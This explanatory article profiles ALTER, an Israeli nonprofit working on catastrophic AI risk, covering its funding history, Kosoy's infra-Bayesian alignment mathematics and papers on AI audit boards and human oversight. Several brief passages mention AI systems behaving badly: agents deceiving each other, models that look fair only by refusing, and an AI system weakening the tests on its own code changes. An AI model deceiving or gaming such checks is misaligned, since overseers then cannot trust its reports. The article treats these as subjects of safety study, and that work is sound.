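# ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience in Israel

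## How ALTER was founded, organised and funded

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small Israeli nonprofit that works on existential and catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. ALTER concentrates on risks from advanced AI and pandemics. Its concern with AI also connects it to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It now works mainly on AI policy, especially international standards for testing and supervising AI systems. David Manheim, its director, began setting it up in 2021.

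ALTER grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where money or effort does the most good and direct it there. Nearly all of ALTER's grants have come from several funders in or close to the movement that prioritise the long-run future. These funders publish many of their awards, so outsiders can check many of the amounts. Much of the other information about ALTER's history comes from its own semiannual updates, posted since 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. ALTER readily admits failures in them, such as a disappointing hire and an unsuccessful application, but the updates are still self-reported.

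### Start-up, 2021 to mid-2022

Manheim's earlier work explains the mix of subjects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $80,000 for him to study the structure of risks from AI. He was also working on biological risk and planned to continue with the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, but the institute could not pay him. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) report in *December 2021* that the same fund instead gave him $70,000 for six months' salary to continue the biorisk and policy work and set up an organisation in Israel. Habryka, who handled the application, wrote that he "did not evaluate this grant in great depth" because the institute would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time.

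A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, added $5,000 for legal and accounting costs. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) noted that Manheim was looking elsewhere for an operating budget.

In June 2022 ALTER announced that it had registered as an *amuta*, the Israeli legal form for a nonprofit association, and had hired an operations manager, Naham Shapiro. A mathematician had also accepted an offer to work on Vanessa Kosoy's alignment research programme. ALTER's funding consisted of a grant from the FTX Future Fund to cover most operations for 18 months, a separate FTX "regrant" for the mathematician, and a tentative award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which finances work on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) reported its award as $400,000 for general support, with the money supplied by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. ALTER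 expected its funding to last through 2024.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could manage up to $1 billion, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. ALTER's share was $320,000, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, five months after ALTER's launch post.

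After FTX failed, ALTER's bank barred it from receiving funds from international organisations because it had taken FTX money, as ALTER reported in early 2023. This held up grants that other funders had already awarded. EA Israel, the local effective altruism group, was a possible source of loans in the meantime. ALTER stopped using the FTX grant and kept it in a separate account while it tried to establish the legal position, including whether the money could go to people FTX had defrauded. It expected to last until the end of 2023, a year earlier than it had previously expected, if the blocked grants eventually arrived.

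By the middle of the year, ALTER (2023) considered the banking trouble largely resolved. An effective altruism donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and the winner decides where all the money goes, had promised money to replace the FTX-funded research post. ALTER would hire someone new for the post because the first hire had gone less well than it hoped.

In the second half of 2023, ALTER settled with the FTX Debtors, the bankrupt companies, and agreed to return everything it had not spent. It did not have to return roughly a third of the initial grant, which it had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If that third applies to the full $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000. These are estimates, because ALTER gave only a fraction and it is unclear whether the Forum's figure includes the regrant for the mathematician.

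### Staff, fellows and the board

The staff has stayed very small. Manheim became full-time director of research and policy in 2023. ALTER has also had a few fellows. Ram Rachum studied how multiple AI agents cooperate and deceive. Rona Tobolsky worked on biosecurity and on a campaign to iodise Israel's salt. Asher Brass became a standards fellow in 2024 while keeping his post at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Shapiro was still writing for ALTER in 2025, on food security.

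ALTER's update for the second half of 2023 named eight board members: Vanessa Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich, Ezra Hausdorff, and two who had just joined, Yonatan Cale and Shahar Avin. ALTER was raising money for Kosoy's research at the same time. It had just won an award mostly for that research and was still deciding how to divide the money between projects, so Kosoy had a direct interest in the decision. The update discloses her board seat and the fundraising for her research but mentions no rule for recusal.

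ALTER was by then moving the research out of ALTER itself. A separate project in the United States, under the fiscal sponsorship of Ashgro (a charity that holds and administers money for projects without their own legal entity), began hiring mathematicians to work on Kosoy's agenda. By mid-2025 ALTER described her team, now called CORAL, as a separate organisation. The separation is incomplete, because Kosoy joined ALTER's payroll in 2024 and ALTER reported in mid-2026 that it still paid her salary, using money from CORAL's own funders. ALTER did not name its board members in that update, so it is unclear whether she still has a seat.

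### From an Israeli research community to international policy

ALTER's first aim was to build up academic and policy work on catastrophic risk in Israel. Its launch post mostly describes a conference to interest Israeli academics in AI safety, followed by grants and other support for those who wanted to continue. In 2023, ALTER started fellowships, an introductory course and weekly co-working sessions. The war that began in October 2023 interrupted much of ALTER's work. The co-working sessions stopped, and its projects with the Israeli government on infectious disease, the Biological Weapons Convention and salt nearly stopped because officials were giving almost all their attention to the war.

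International work was easier to keep going. Manheim reported in a May 2024 Forum post, *ALTER Israel* (Davidmanheim, 2024), that ALTER had joined the AI safety consortium of the US standards agency NIST and had co-hosted a meeting on how outside organisations can contribute to standards. By December ALTER was calling AI policy and standards its primary focus. It had attended meetings of the Israeli parliament's science and technology committee, but thought Israeli regulation unlikely to have much direct effect.

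The war probably explains only part of the change. ALTER also lacked the money to pay promising safety researchers in Israel. Standards work was much more affordable for an organisation of its size, because a single expert can take part in drafting a standard, as Manheim was doing. The grants ALTER announced in mid-2025 were for AI policy alone, which reinforced a choice it had already made.

### Grants, contracts and lobbying

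At the end of 2023, ALTER was dividing up a $339,900 award from SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme of which Tallinn was also the largest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF used them as inputs, so that applicants to both would not receive too much. In ALTER's own breakdown, $316,900 came from Lightspeed for mathematical alignment research and $23,000 came from SFF. SFF's announcement put the whole sum under Lightspeed, while its cumulative grant list shows the $23,000 as SFF's. Both refer to the same award, so adding the two figures would count the $23,000 twice.

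The Forum's topic page correctly lists $423,000 from SFF and $316,900 from Lightspeed, but dates these totals to July 2022, more than a year before the joint award. Evidently someone updated the figures without changing the date; according to a mirror copy of the EA Forum entry, Manheim last edited the page in May 2024. The page also lists "over $150,000" for ALTER from Effective Altruism Funds. That total must include the $80,000 that went to Manheim for his research on AI risk, since the two start-up grants come to $75,000.

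Most of the joint award was for mathematics, so ALTER's core work was short of money for 2024, and contracts filled the gap. RAND, the American policy research organisation, hired Manheim through ALTER as a consultant, mainly on biological risk and its overlap with AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, contracted with Ashgro for Kosoy's research. Ashgro subcontracted to ALTER, which employed her and also charged for a little of Manheim's time for management. In December 2024 ALTER expected these contracts to provide almost all of its 2025 income.

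ALTER can spend contract income more freely than grant income. A restricted grant must go towards a purpose that the funder has approved, and ALTER cannot use its nonprofit grants for lobbying at all. Once ALTER has done the work for a contract and covered its costs, it can spend what remains as it likes, including on lobbying. That is how it could afford a political lobbyist for the salt campaign, which was inexpensive but had been difficult to fund otherwise. However, contract work takes up staff time on the client's questions, and the income stops when the contract ends. In December 2024, ALTER did not know whether either contract would run past October 2025.

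ALTER had hoped that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would provide a financial cushion. SFF gave it a small Speculation Grant, an advance that an individual grantor can make before a round is complete, but nothing in the main round. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has no entry for ALTER. Competition was heavy, but this was still a fairly clear rejection. The fund recommended $19 million, well above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million, and its process was designed to favour projects that at least one assessor is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. Applicants with a Speculation Grant were also eligible for assessment in all three of that year's tracks, which had twelve assessors between them.

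ALTER published the feedback. One grantor wrote that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER replied that this was a slight misapprehension, since its policy work was almost exclusively international and only its talent development was mainly domestic. That seems a fair answer for 2024, though an assessor who remembered the launch post could easily have made the mistake. Another grantor found generalist organisations with several priorities harder to evaluate. ALTER called this "unfortunate" but did not rebut it. The grantor had a point, since ALTER has only a few people and the update that includes this criticism covers AI standards, the European Union's code of practice for AI, mathematical alignment, bioweapons diplomacy and table salt.

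In mid-2025 ALTER announced a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year, and two more SFF Speculation Grants. All three grants were for AI policy only.

| Period | Funder or client | Amount | Terms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $5,000 | Legal and accounting costs | Daniel and colleagues |
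| Late 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Manheim's salary for six months and set-up | Bergal and colleagues |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000 | Mostly operations; about two thirds returned | EA Forum |
| First half of 2022 | SFF | $400,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants and SFF | $339,900 jointly | $316,900 of it for mathematical alignment research | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
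| 2024 to 2026 at the latest | RAND | Not stated | Contract | Davidmanheim |
| From 2024 | ARIA, through Ashgro | Not stated | Subcontract for Kosoy's research | ALTER |
| 2024 | SFF | Not stated | Small Speculation Grant | ALTER |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Not stated | AI policy only | ALTER |
| 2025 | SFF | $60,000, plus a $22,000 matching pledge | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

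SFF's $60,000 for 2025 may already include that year's two Speculation Grants, because SFF normally deducts such advances from its final award. The funders' pages therefore show $874,900 for ALTER between 2021 and 2025, excluding FTX and the matching pledge. More than a third of this was for mathematical alignment research. The contracts could add considerably to the total, but ALTER's updates do not give their value.

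By mid-2026 the RAND work had ended. ALTER described itself as tentatively funded to the end of 2028, mainly by Coefficient Giving and SFF Speculation matching grants, though the grants for its base budget were not yet final. It gave no amounts. As of November, SFF's published list did not include ALTER for the 2026 round, but Speculation Grants do not always appear there. CORAL has separate funding until about the end of 2027. The expected grants would not cover the extra staff ALTER wants to hire for international AI policy and for work on AI and biology. ALTER has also lost one of the two contracts that gave it money to spend on lobbying.

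## Support for alignment research: Vanessa Kosoy's agenda and researchers in Israel

The mathematical research ALTER has supported follows the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme to base AI alignment on a theory of agents that learn. An agent here is any system that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan towards a goal. Kosoy is a doctoral student at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, and leads the research group CORAL (Computational Rational Agents Laboratory). ALTER has also tried to interest other Israeli researchers in AI safety through a conference, fellowships and a prize.

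### Why Kosoy wants proofs

Kosoy set out her reasons in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she compares the theory she wants with cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, such as that users choose passwords that are hard to guess, and then only have to worry about whether those assumptions hold. A proof that an AI design is aligned would likewise leave engineers to check that the real system meets the proof's assumptions. Kosoy still thinks this is much better than a chain of informal arguments, any of which could be wrong or hide an assumption. She doubts that experiments alone would be enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will hold for larger systems or new settings.

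Many of the results Kosoy wants to prove are regret bounds. Regret is the reward an agent could have expected if it had known the truth from the start, minus the reward it actually gets while learning. A regret bound is a ceiling on this loss that holds whichever of the agent's hypotheses is true. If the ceiling is the square root of the number of rounds, the agent loses at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so its maximum average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling.

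A regret bound is impossible if an early mistake can be permanent. For example, an agent might face two buttons, one bringing lasting reward and the other lasting misery, without knowing which is which. Whatever it does, it will do terribly under one of the two possible arrangements. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps. Traps remain a serious gap in the theory because the real world is full of them.

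Another gap concerns which hypotheses the agent can consider. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability (together, its prior) and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if the truth is on the list. But the real world is far too complicated to be on any list a computer could work through, and it may contain other agents as complex as the learner.

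An introduction to Kosoy's approach, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses a coin to show how a Bayesian agent can go wrong. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. In fact the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the agent puts the probability of heads at exactly two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. More data does not help, because at the end of every long run the agent still gives about two-thirds probability to the outcome that is about to stop coming up.

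A longer list of hypotheses would cover this coin, but other patterns would still fall outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which is always worse. Its rule is to take the worse action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and to switch permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. If all the agent's hypotheses treat observations as independent random draws, a long alternation is so unlikely that the rule has very low expected regret. But if the observations do alternate forever, the agent always takes the worse action. The rule is contrived, as the post notes, but it shows that low regret on the listed hypotheses does not always carry over to other worlds.

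### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is the part of the agenda that deals with this problem. It allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the hypothesis counts as true as long as the world's behaviour stays within the set. The agent calculates the lowest expected value each action could have under any distribution in the set, then picks the action for which this value is highest.

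A simplified version of a betting example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the difference. An opponent, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions with independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Omega picks one question to ask, and the agent can bet on "yes" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob has a single prior, in which Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the answers. He therefore expects to be right half the time:

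0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05

Bob bets. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, agrees about the answers but allows for every way in which Omega might choose between the questions. In the worst case Omega knows the answers and asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time:

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution in Ingrid's set, so she refuses. If Omega does choose this way, Bob loses almost 48 cents a round on average.

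Bob could have included a cheating Omega in his prior. The full example makes this harder, because agents may also bet on "no" and Omega predicts their bets. Bob could then foresee his losses only by believing that his bet somehow changes the answer.

Ingrid's caution loses her 5 cents a round if Omega picks questions at random. She can get most of this back if she has several hypotheses, including that Omega picks at random, and learns over many rounds which ones she can rely on. However, the guarantee is only as good as her most informative true hypothesis. If her only true hypothesis is that almost anything may happen, the worst case is very bad, and a guarantee of doing no worse is nearly worthless. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concluded that the general guarantees then available were "pretty weak", but suggested that the theory might be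 getting closer to the problem.

### What Appel and Kosoy proved

In 2025, Alexander Appel of CORAL presented stronger guarantees at COLT, a conference on the mathematics of machine learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a household robot as one example. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but not the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot.

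In the paper's setting, an agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for every action. The environment may use any distribution in the set, may change it from round to round and may take the whole history into account. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that the agent could have guaranteed itself per round if it had known the true hypothesis. Their main theorem is an upper limit:

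regret ≤ 2T × D + α + 2Tδ

D measures how hard the problem is. It is roughly the reward per round that the agent can lose because it cannot yet tell some hypotheses apart from its current estimate, and it normally shrinks as the estimates improve. The symbol α stands for the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward, and δ for the probability that the estimation method fails.

The α term is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action yields a reward of at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction is too high but consistent with the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy address this by treating the estimates like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that gains wealth when the market's forecast is wrong according to that hypothesis,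 and an extra, pessimistic bettor gains wealth when the forecast overstates the reward. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error.

The theorem also has a partial converse. If D shrinks too slowly as the estimates improve, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as a power of T below 1. But the upper and lower bounds on regret can be far apart. In one case, the upper bound grows as T to the power 3/4 and the lower bound as the square root of T.

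Appel and Kosoy also applied the theorem to agents that act in repeated episodes with a finite number of possible states. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3, and theirs grows as the square root of T. For a million episodes, that factor is 1,000 instead of 10,000. But the new bound grows much faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. A scene described by 50 yes-or-no facts has more than a quadrillion possible states, and neither bound is useful in practice for a problem of that size.

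The paper's main omission is computing time. Its algorithm for episodes is not efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a fast one could match its regret. Kosoy and Pathak partly addressed the wider problem of computing time in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Kosoy introduced the infra-Bayesian version in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

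Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for one special case, where rewards are linear and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome through linear equations. A simple version of their method plays one option for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It expands its set of possible outcomes only if the average falls outside that set. The full method achieves regret of about the square root of T, which is close to the best possible. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also solve thousands of problems that have no known fast method. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step", and the hardness proofs leave little room to extend it directly.

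### The distance from neural networks

The AI systems that companies build are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and nobody has shown that they hold sets of distributions or choose by the worst case. A proof about Appel and Kosoy's algorithm does not apply to a system that works differently. If neural networks remain the way to build powerful AI, the agenda could succeed as mathematics without making those systems safer.

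Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that theory helps even when nobody uses it for calculations, much as an engineer thinks better about engines after learning what heat and work are. She also expects theory and experiment together to predict the behaviour of new systems far better than experiment alone. These are good arguments for having some theory of neural networks, but weaker arguments for Kosoy's theory unless it turns out to describe them.

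CORAL is working on what it calls compositional learning theory, which studies how learners can exploit the fact that the world's regularities are built from simpler parts. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for funding, Kosoy writes that this work might explain why neural networks cope so well with new data, or lead to competitive algorithms that come with guarantees. In a post whose opening appears on Pulse Augur, a site that aggregates AI research, she describes a planned series of papers on sequence prediction as the first major inroad in this direction. The COLT paper and the bandit results do not address compositional learning.

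In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy argues more radically that the usual order of work is wrong and theory should come first. She objects that step-by-step safety work on opaque AI requires doing the riskiest kind of research. This argument is less persuasive because others are not waiting for the theory. In 2023 she wrote that she was fairly optimistic about reaching a solution but much less sure it would come in time, with most of the work still ahead. Results since then have advanced the mathematics but do little to show whether a solution will come in time.

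### What ALTER did for the agenda

ALTER first tried to find collaborators for Kosoy. Its first hire was disappointing, so Kosoy would give future recruits more guidance and hire people only once she understood their concrete plans (ALTER, 2023). ALTER also considered a research manager critical, but had no money for one and expected suitable candidates to be hard to find.

ALTER also used a prize competition to find researchers. In September 2022 it offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 1, 2023. Individuals and teams could submit either a paper or posts on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. Winners might also get a research job at ALTER. ALTER does not seem to have announced a winner, and it is unclear whether it ever paid the prize.

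The US project under Ashgro went better. It hired Appel in the first half of 2024, when ALTER still reported "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs". The COLT paper appeared as a preprint in April 2025. Kosoy's own post at ALTER was for work on Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme to find mathematical guarantees of AI safety. ALTER (2024) described her as the principal investigator, in charge of the team in the United States.

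CORAL is now separate from ALTER, apart from some administrative support, and is still tiny. When the team was just Kosoy and Appel, Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher but raised nothing. By October 2026, Vinayak Pathak was also publishing from CORAL.

Appel and Kosoy thank four funders, including ARIA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long backed Kosoy's work, but do not mention ALTER. Another of the four, Effective Ventures, managed the donor lottery whose winner had promised ALTER money for this research. ALTER therefore helped with fundraising and employment, which matter a good deal to a group of two or three people, but had much less to do with the mathematics.

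### Researchers in Israel

ALTER held a conference at the Technion in 2022 to reach people outside AI safety, mainly those who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, rather than for new safety research. The Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* (2022) records that Manheim organised it with Erez Firt, a philosopher who directed a centre for the humanities and AI at the Technion and the University of Haifa. The best-known speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

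The conference led to at least one fellowship. ALTER met Ram Rachum through it and agreed in May 2023 to fund him for six months. In *Research update*, Rachum (2023) wrote that he had been looking for a sponsor for a year while using up his savings, so the money probably made a difference to him. He worked on deception among AI agents with Israeli academics and researchers at Google DeepMind. He also helped to organise a London conference on when AI systems should disobey.

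Research of this kind could have harmful uses. Work on how AI agents deceive each other, for instance, might help people prevent deception or build better deceivers. Manheim screened proposals, but ALTER acknowledged that he had limited ability to judge them, especially where the risks were not obvious. It therefore relied on informal advice from safety researchers elsewhere and on finding more expert mentors for fellows, and called this a bottleneck.

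The problem applies to Kosoy's research too, since an algorithm that could compete with neural networks would also advance capabilities. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* she accepts that irresponsible people could misuse theoretical discoveries, but argues that they would usually have to take further steps to turn theory into practice, which lowers the risk without removing it.

ALTER had planned a second round of its introductory course before the war interrupted its local work. Its next big effort to attract Israeli researchers was an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel, which ALTER (2025) announced late that year jointly with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence. Entries were due December 31. The advisers for the final review were Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing theorist.

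ALTER (2026) reported mid-year that the judges had chosen a winner, but did not name the winner. An honourable mention went to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi, according to the Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi, Graduate Students in the Faculty* (2026). The Technion calls the prize the Israeli National AI Safety Research Award and does not mention ALTER, but it is almost certainly the same prize.

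Himelstein and Levi studied how researchers test language models for prejudice. A typical test asks a multiple-choice question about, say, men, women and professions, and counts "cannot be determined" as a fair answer. They found that many models look fair only because they refuse to answer. When they got the models to answer, the responses showed substantial stereotyping. This subject is not closely related to human extinction, but treating a refusal as the absence of a problem would be just as misleading in tests for more dangerous behaviour. They presented the paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026, weeks after the prize deadline, so the prize is very unlikely to have drawn them to the subject.

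## AI audits, human oversight and international standards

A company can truthfully report that its AI system passed a check, even if the check tested very little. For example, a model can look fair only because it refuses to answer. Most of ALTER's policy work is about what would count as a good check. Manheim has co-written papers on who should set the rules for audits and on when a human supervisor is actually overseeing an AI system, and he works with committees that draft international standards.

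### The case for an audit standards board

An AI audit examines what a system does, or how a company builds and runs it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits from the rules related to them. A standard for AI systems sets out what a system or its maker must do, such as keeping copyrighted books out of the training data. An audit standard tells auditors how to work, such as which records to inspect when they look for those books. An audit can therefore go well even if it finds serious problems, as when an accountant correctly reports that a company is insolvent.

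Their argument for a board starts with companies that audit themselves. Internal auditors know the system and can easily talk to its engineers, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company that sets and marks its own tests. People would not accept a business refusing an outside audit of its accounts on the grounds that it had already checked them.

Outside auditors are more credible, but they depend on the company for access. The company can demand a confidentiality agreement, and an auditor who objects may lose the work. Manheim and colleagues would accept confidentiality, and even auditors based inside the company, if the agreement itself were public, so that readers knew what the auditors could not say. A standard that applied to every auditor could require companies to publish these agreements, which a single auditor is in no position to insist on.

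If AI companies write that standard, they decide how strictly others may examine them. Manheim and colleagues worry about this with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, though they welcome its interest in standards. If governments write it, the rules may change too slowly. A safety standard that suited ChatGPT at its release would have been badly out of date a year later, when the product ran on a different model and could handle images. The questions in fixed tests also leak, so developers can train on them or pick whichever version happens to score well.

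Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board, independent of any one company or government, that would keep revising the rules for AI audits. Accounting boards do something similar when they issue guidance on a new kind of transaction. The audits would cover a company's management and safety culture as well as its models, from data collection until after release.

Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to publish problems that a company fixed during the audit. In accounting, a firm that has misled its auditors about one figure is suspect on the others, even after it corrects that figure. Another reason is that AI developers often train away dangerous behaviours they find before release, and users may be able to bring those behaviours back with further training.

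Manheim and colleagues' comparison with accounting is flawed because the boards they name, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and its international counterpart, mainly write rules for what companies put in their accounts. Other bodies write the rules for auditors. For companies listed in the United States, this is done by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron fraud. The comparison therefore blurs the paper's careful distinction between standards and audit standards. The oversight board is a better precedent, but it has legal powers and answers to a government regulator, so it differs considerably from the independent and flexible body that Manheim and colleagues have in mind.

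### Capture and delay

The paper explains well why the present arrangements are weak, but does much less to show that a board would avoid the same weaknesses. The board would need companies to cooperate, and Manheim and colleagues leave open who would pay for the board and how it would be governed. They concede that a board would not by itself solve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over those who are supposed to check it.

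FASB's own history is not encouraging, because even an independent board with technical expertise took more than ten years to make a change that industry disliked. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies and many members of Congress objected, and FASB settled for asking companies to disclose the cost. It did not require them to deduct the cost from profits until 2004.

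AI evaluators already face a version of this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has written minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conditions' check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the conditions cannot stop companies from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. A board could easily write stricter rules about jobs. Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to deal with, unless they have a legal right of access or someone other than the company chooses them.

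Manheim and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much power the board should have. In one passage, audits only establish facts, and lawmakers decide what to require. In another, standards bodies set tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. A board that only publishes methods can change them quickly because little depends on them. If its tests could stop a product worth billions of dollars, companies would contest the details, and the board would probably change them much more slowly.

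### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for the most capable AI models. It would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision. AI companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.

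Hassabis and Manheim both want tests that keep up with the technology. Hassabis suggests updating them about every three months and eventually keeping some secret from the companies. But the organization he proposes would run tests itself, with help from outside auditors, while Manheim's might only publish rules for auditors. Hassabis also focuses on the finished model. Manheim and colleagues think this is inadequate because, for example, someone may have tampered with the training data in a way that leaves no visible trace in the model.

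Hassabis is clearer about the powers and funding of the body he proposes. It could eventually keep a model off the market or coordinate a slowdown, and most of its funding would come from industry. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that he wants a majority of the board to be independent. This would help protect the body from industry capture, though the companies would still fund it and advise on its first tests.

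ALTER suggested that its paper might have influenced Hassabis. In its July update, it reported that language models estimated a 40% probability that the paper had "substantively informed" the proposal, directly or indirectly. ALTER did not say which models it used or how it worded the question. Language models can compare the two texts, but they have no information about what Hassabis or his staff read, so the estimate mostly reflects how similar the proposals look and how plausible a connection sounds.

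The similarity between Hassabis's essay and the ALTER paper is weak evidence of influence because many people were proposing outside checks on AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had done so in January, and one of its co-authors, Aidan Homewood, also wrote a paper with Manheim. Hassabis's essay does not cite the ALTER paper, and the ALTER paper does not use FINRA as an example. ALTER could have asked the same models about several other papers on AI auditing. If each had also come out near 40%, the figure would not distinguish ALTER's paper from the others. Without that comparison, the estimate is almost worthless as evidence of influence.

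Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but as of early December it does not appear to exist. Attention has since moved to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, welcomes calls for this from company leaders including Hassabis. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose the terms of their access, which is close to what Manheim and colleagues had asked for. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. If they succeed, someone will have to decide how auditors should work, even if no one sets up a board.

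### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" of AI without explaining what it involves. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control means operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, such as a spending limit in the software or a person who can stop a transaction. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and includes reviews of past decisions, appeals and accident reports. The paper also classifies red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before release, as oversight. Red-teaming can reveal a danger, but someone must then use control to prevent it.

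A human "in the loop" is usually a person whose approval an automated process needs, but this person may provide neither control nor oversight. To prevent a failure, they must understand what they are looking at and be able to step in before the harm occurs. Even to detect it afterwards, they need to know what a failure looks like. An official who had to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The official would probably approve nearly all of them, and the signature would make it look as if a person had made each decision.

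Some systems are safe without a human supervisor. A car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to build in precise limits. General-purpose AI is much harder to limit this way because nobody can list every situation it will be used in. Safeguarded AI, the British programme that has helped fund Kosoy's work, is seeking mathematical guarantees that might eventually help. Until something like this works, Manheim and Homewood think meaningful supervision of some systems may be impossible.

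They want companies that claim to supervise an AI system to document how they do it, and they offer a template with seven fields for this. The table shows the template filled in for an invented but ordinary case, an AI system that proposes changes to a company's payment software.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | A programmer approves each change before it goes live |
| Time and type | During operation; human control |
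| Risks addressed | Faults that stop payments or expose customers' data |
| Human involvement | The programmer reads the change and the test results, and can reject it |
| Conditions for it to work | Changes are small, and the programmer knows the software and has time to read them |
| Ways it can fail | Approval becomes routine; a change breaks a distant part of the software; the AI system weakens the tests |
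| Review plan | Plant known faults every month and count how many programmers catch; repeat when the AI system gets new permissions |

Manheim and Homewood are doubtful about this kind of supervision, because even a system's own developers often do not understand everything a change will affect. They suggest a rough measure of how well supervision works, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If programmers properly read 80% of the changes, spot half the faults in those and fix 90% of the faults they spot, they fix only 36% of all the faults (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36). The company could still truthfully say that a human approved every change.

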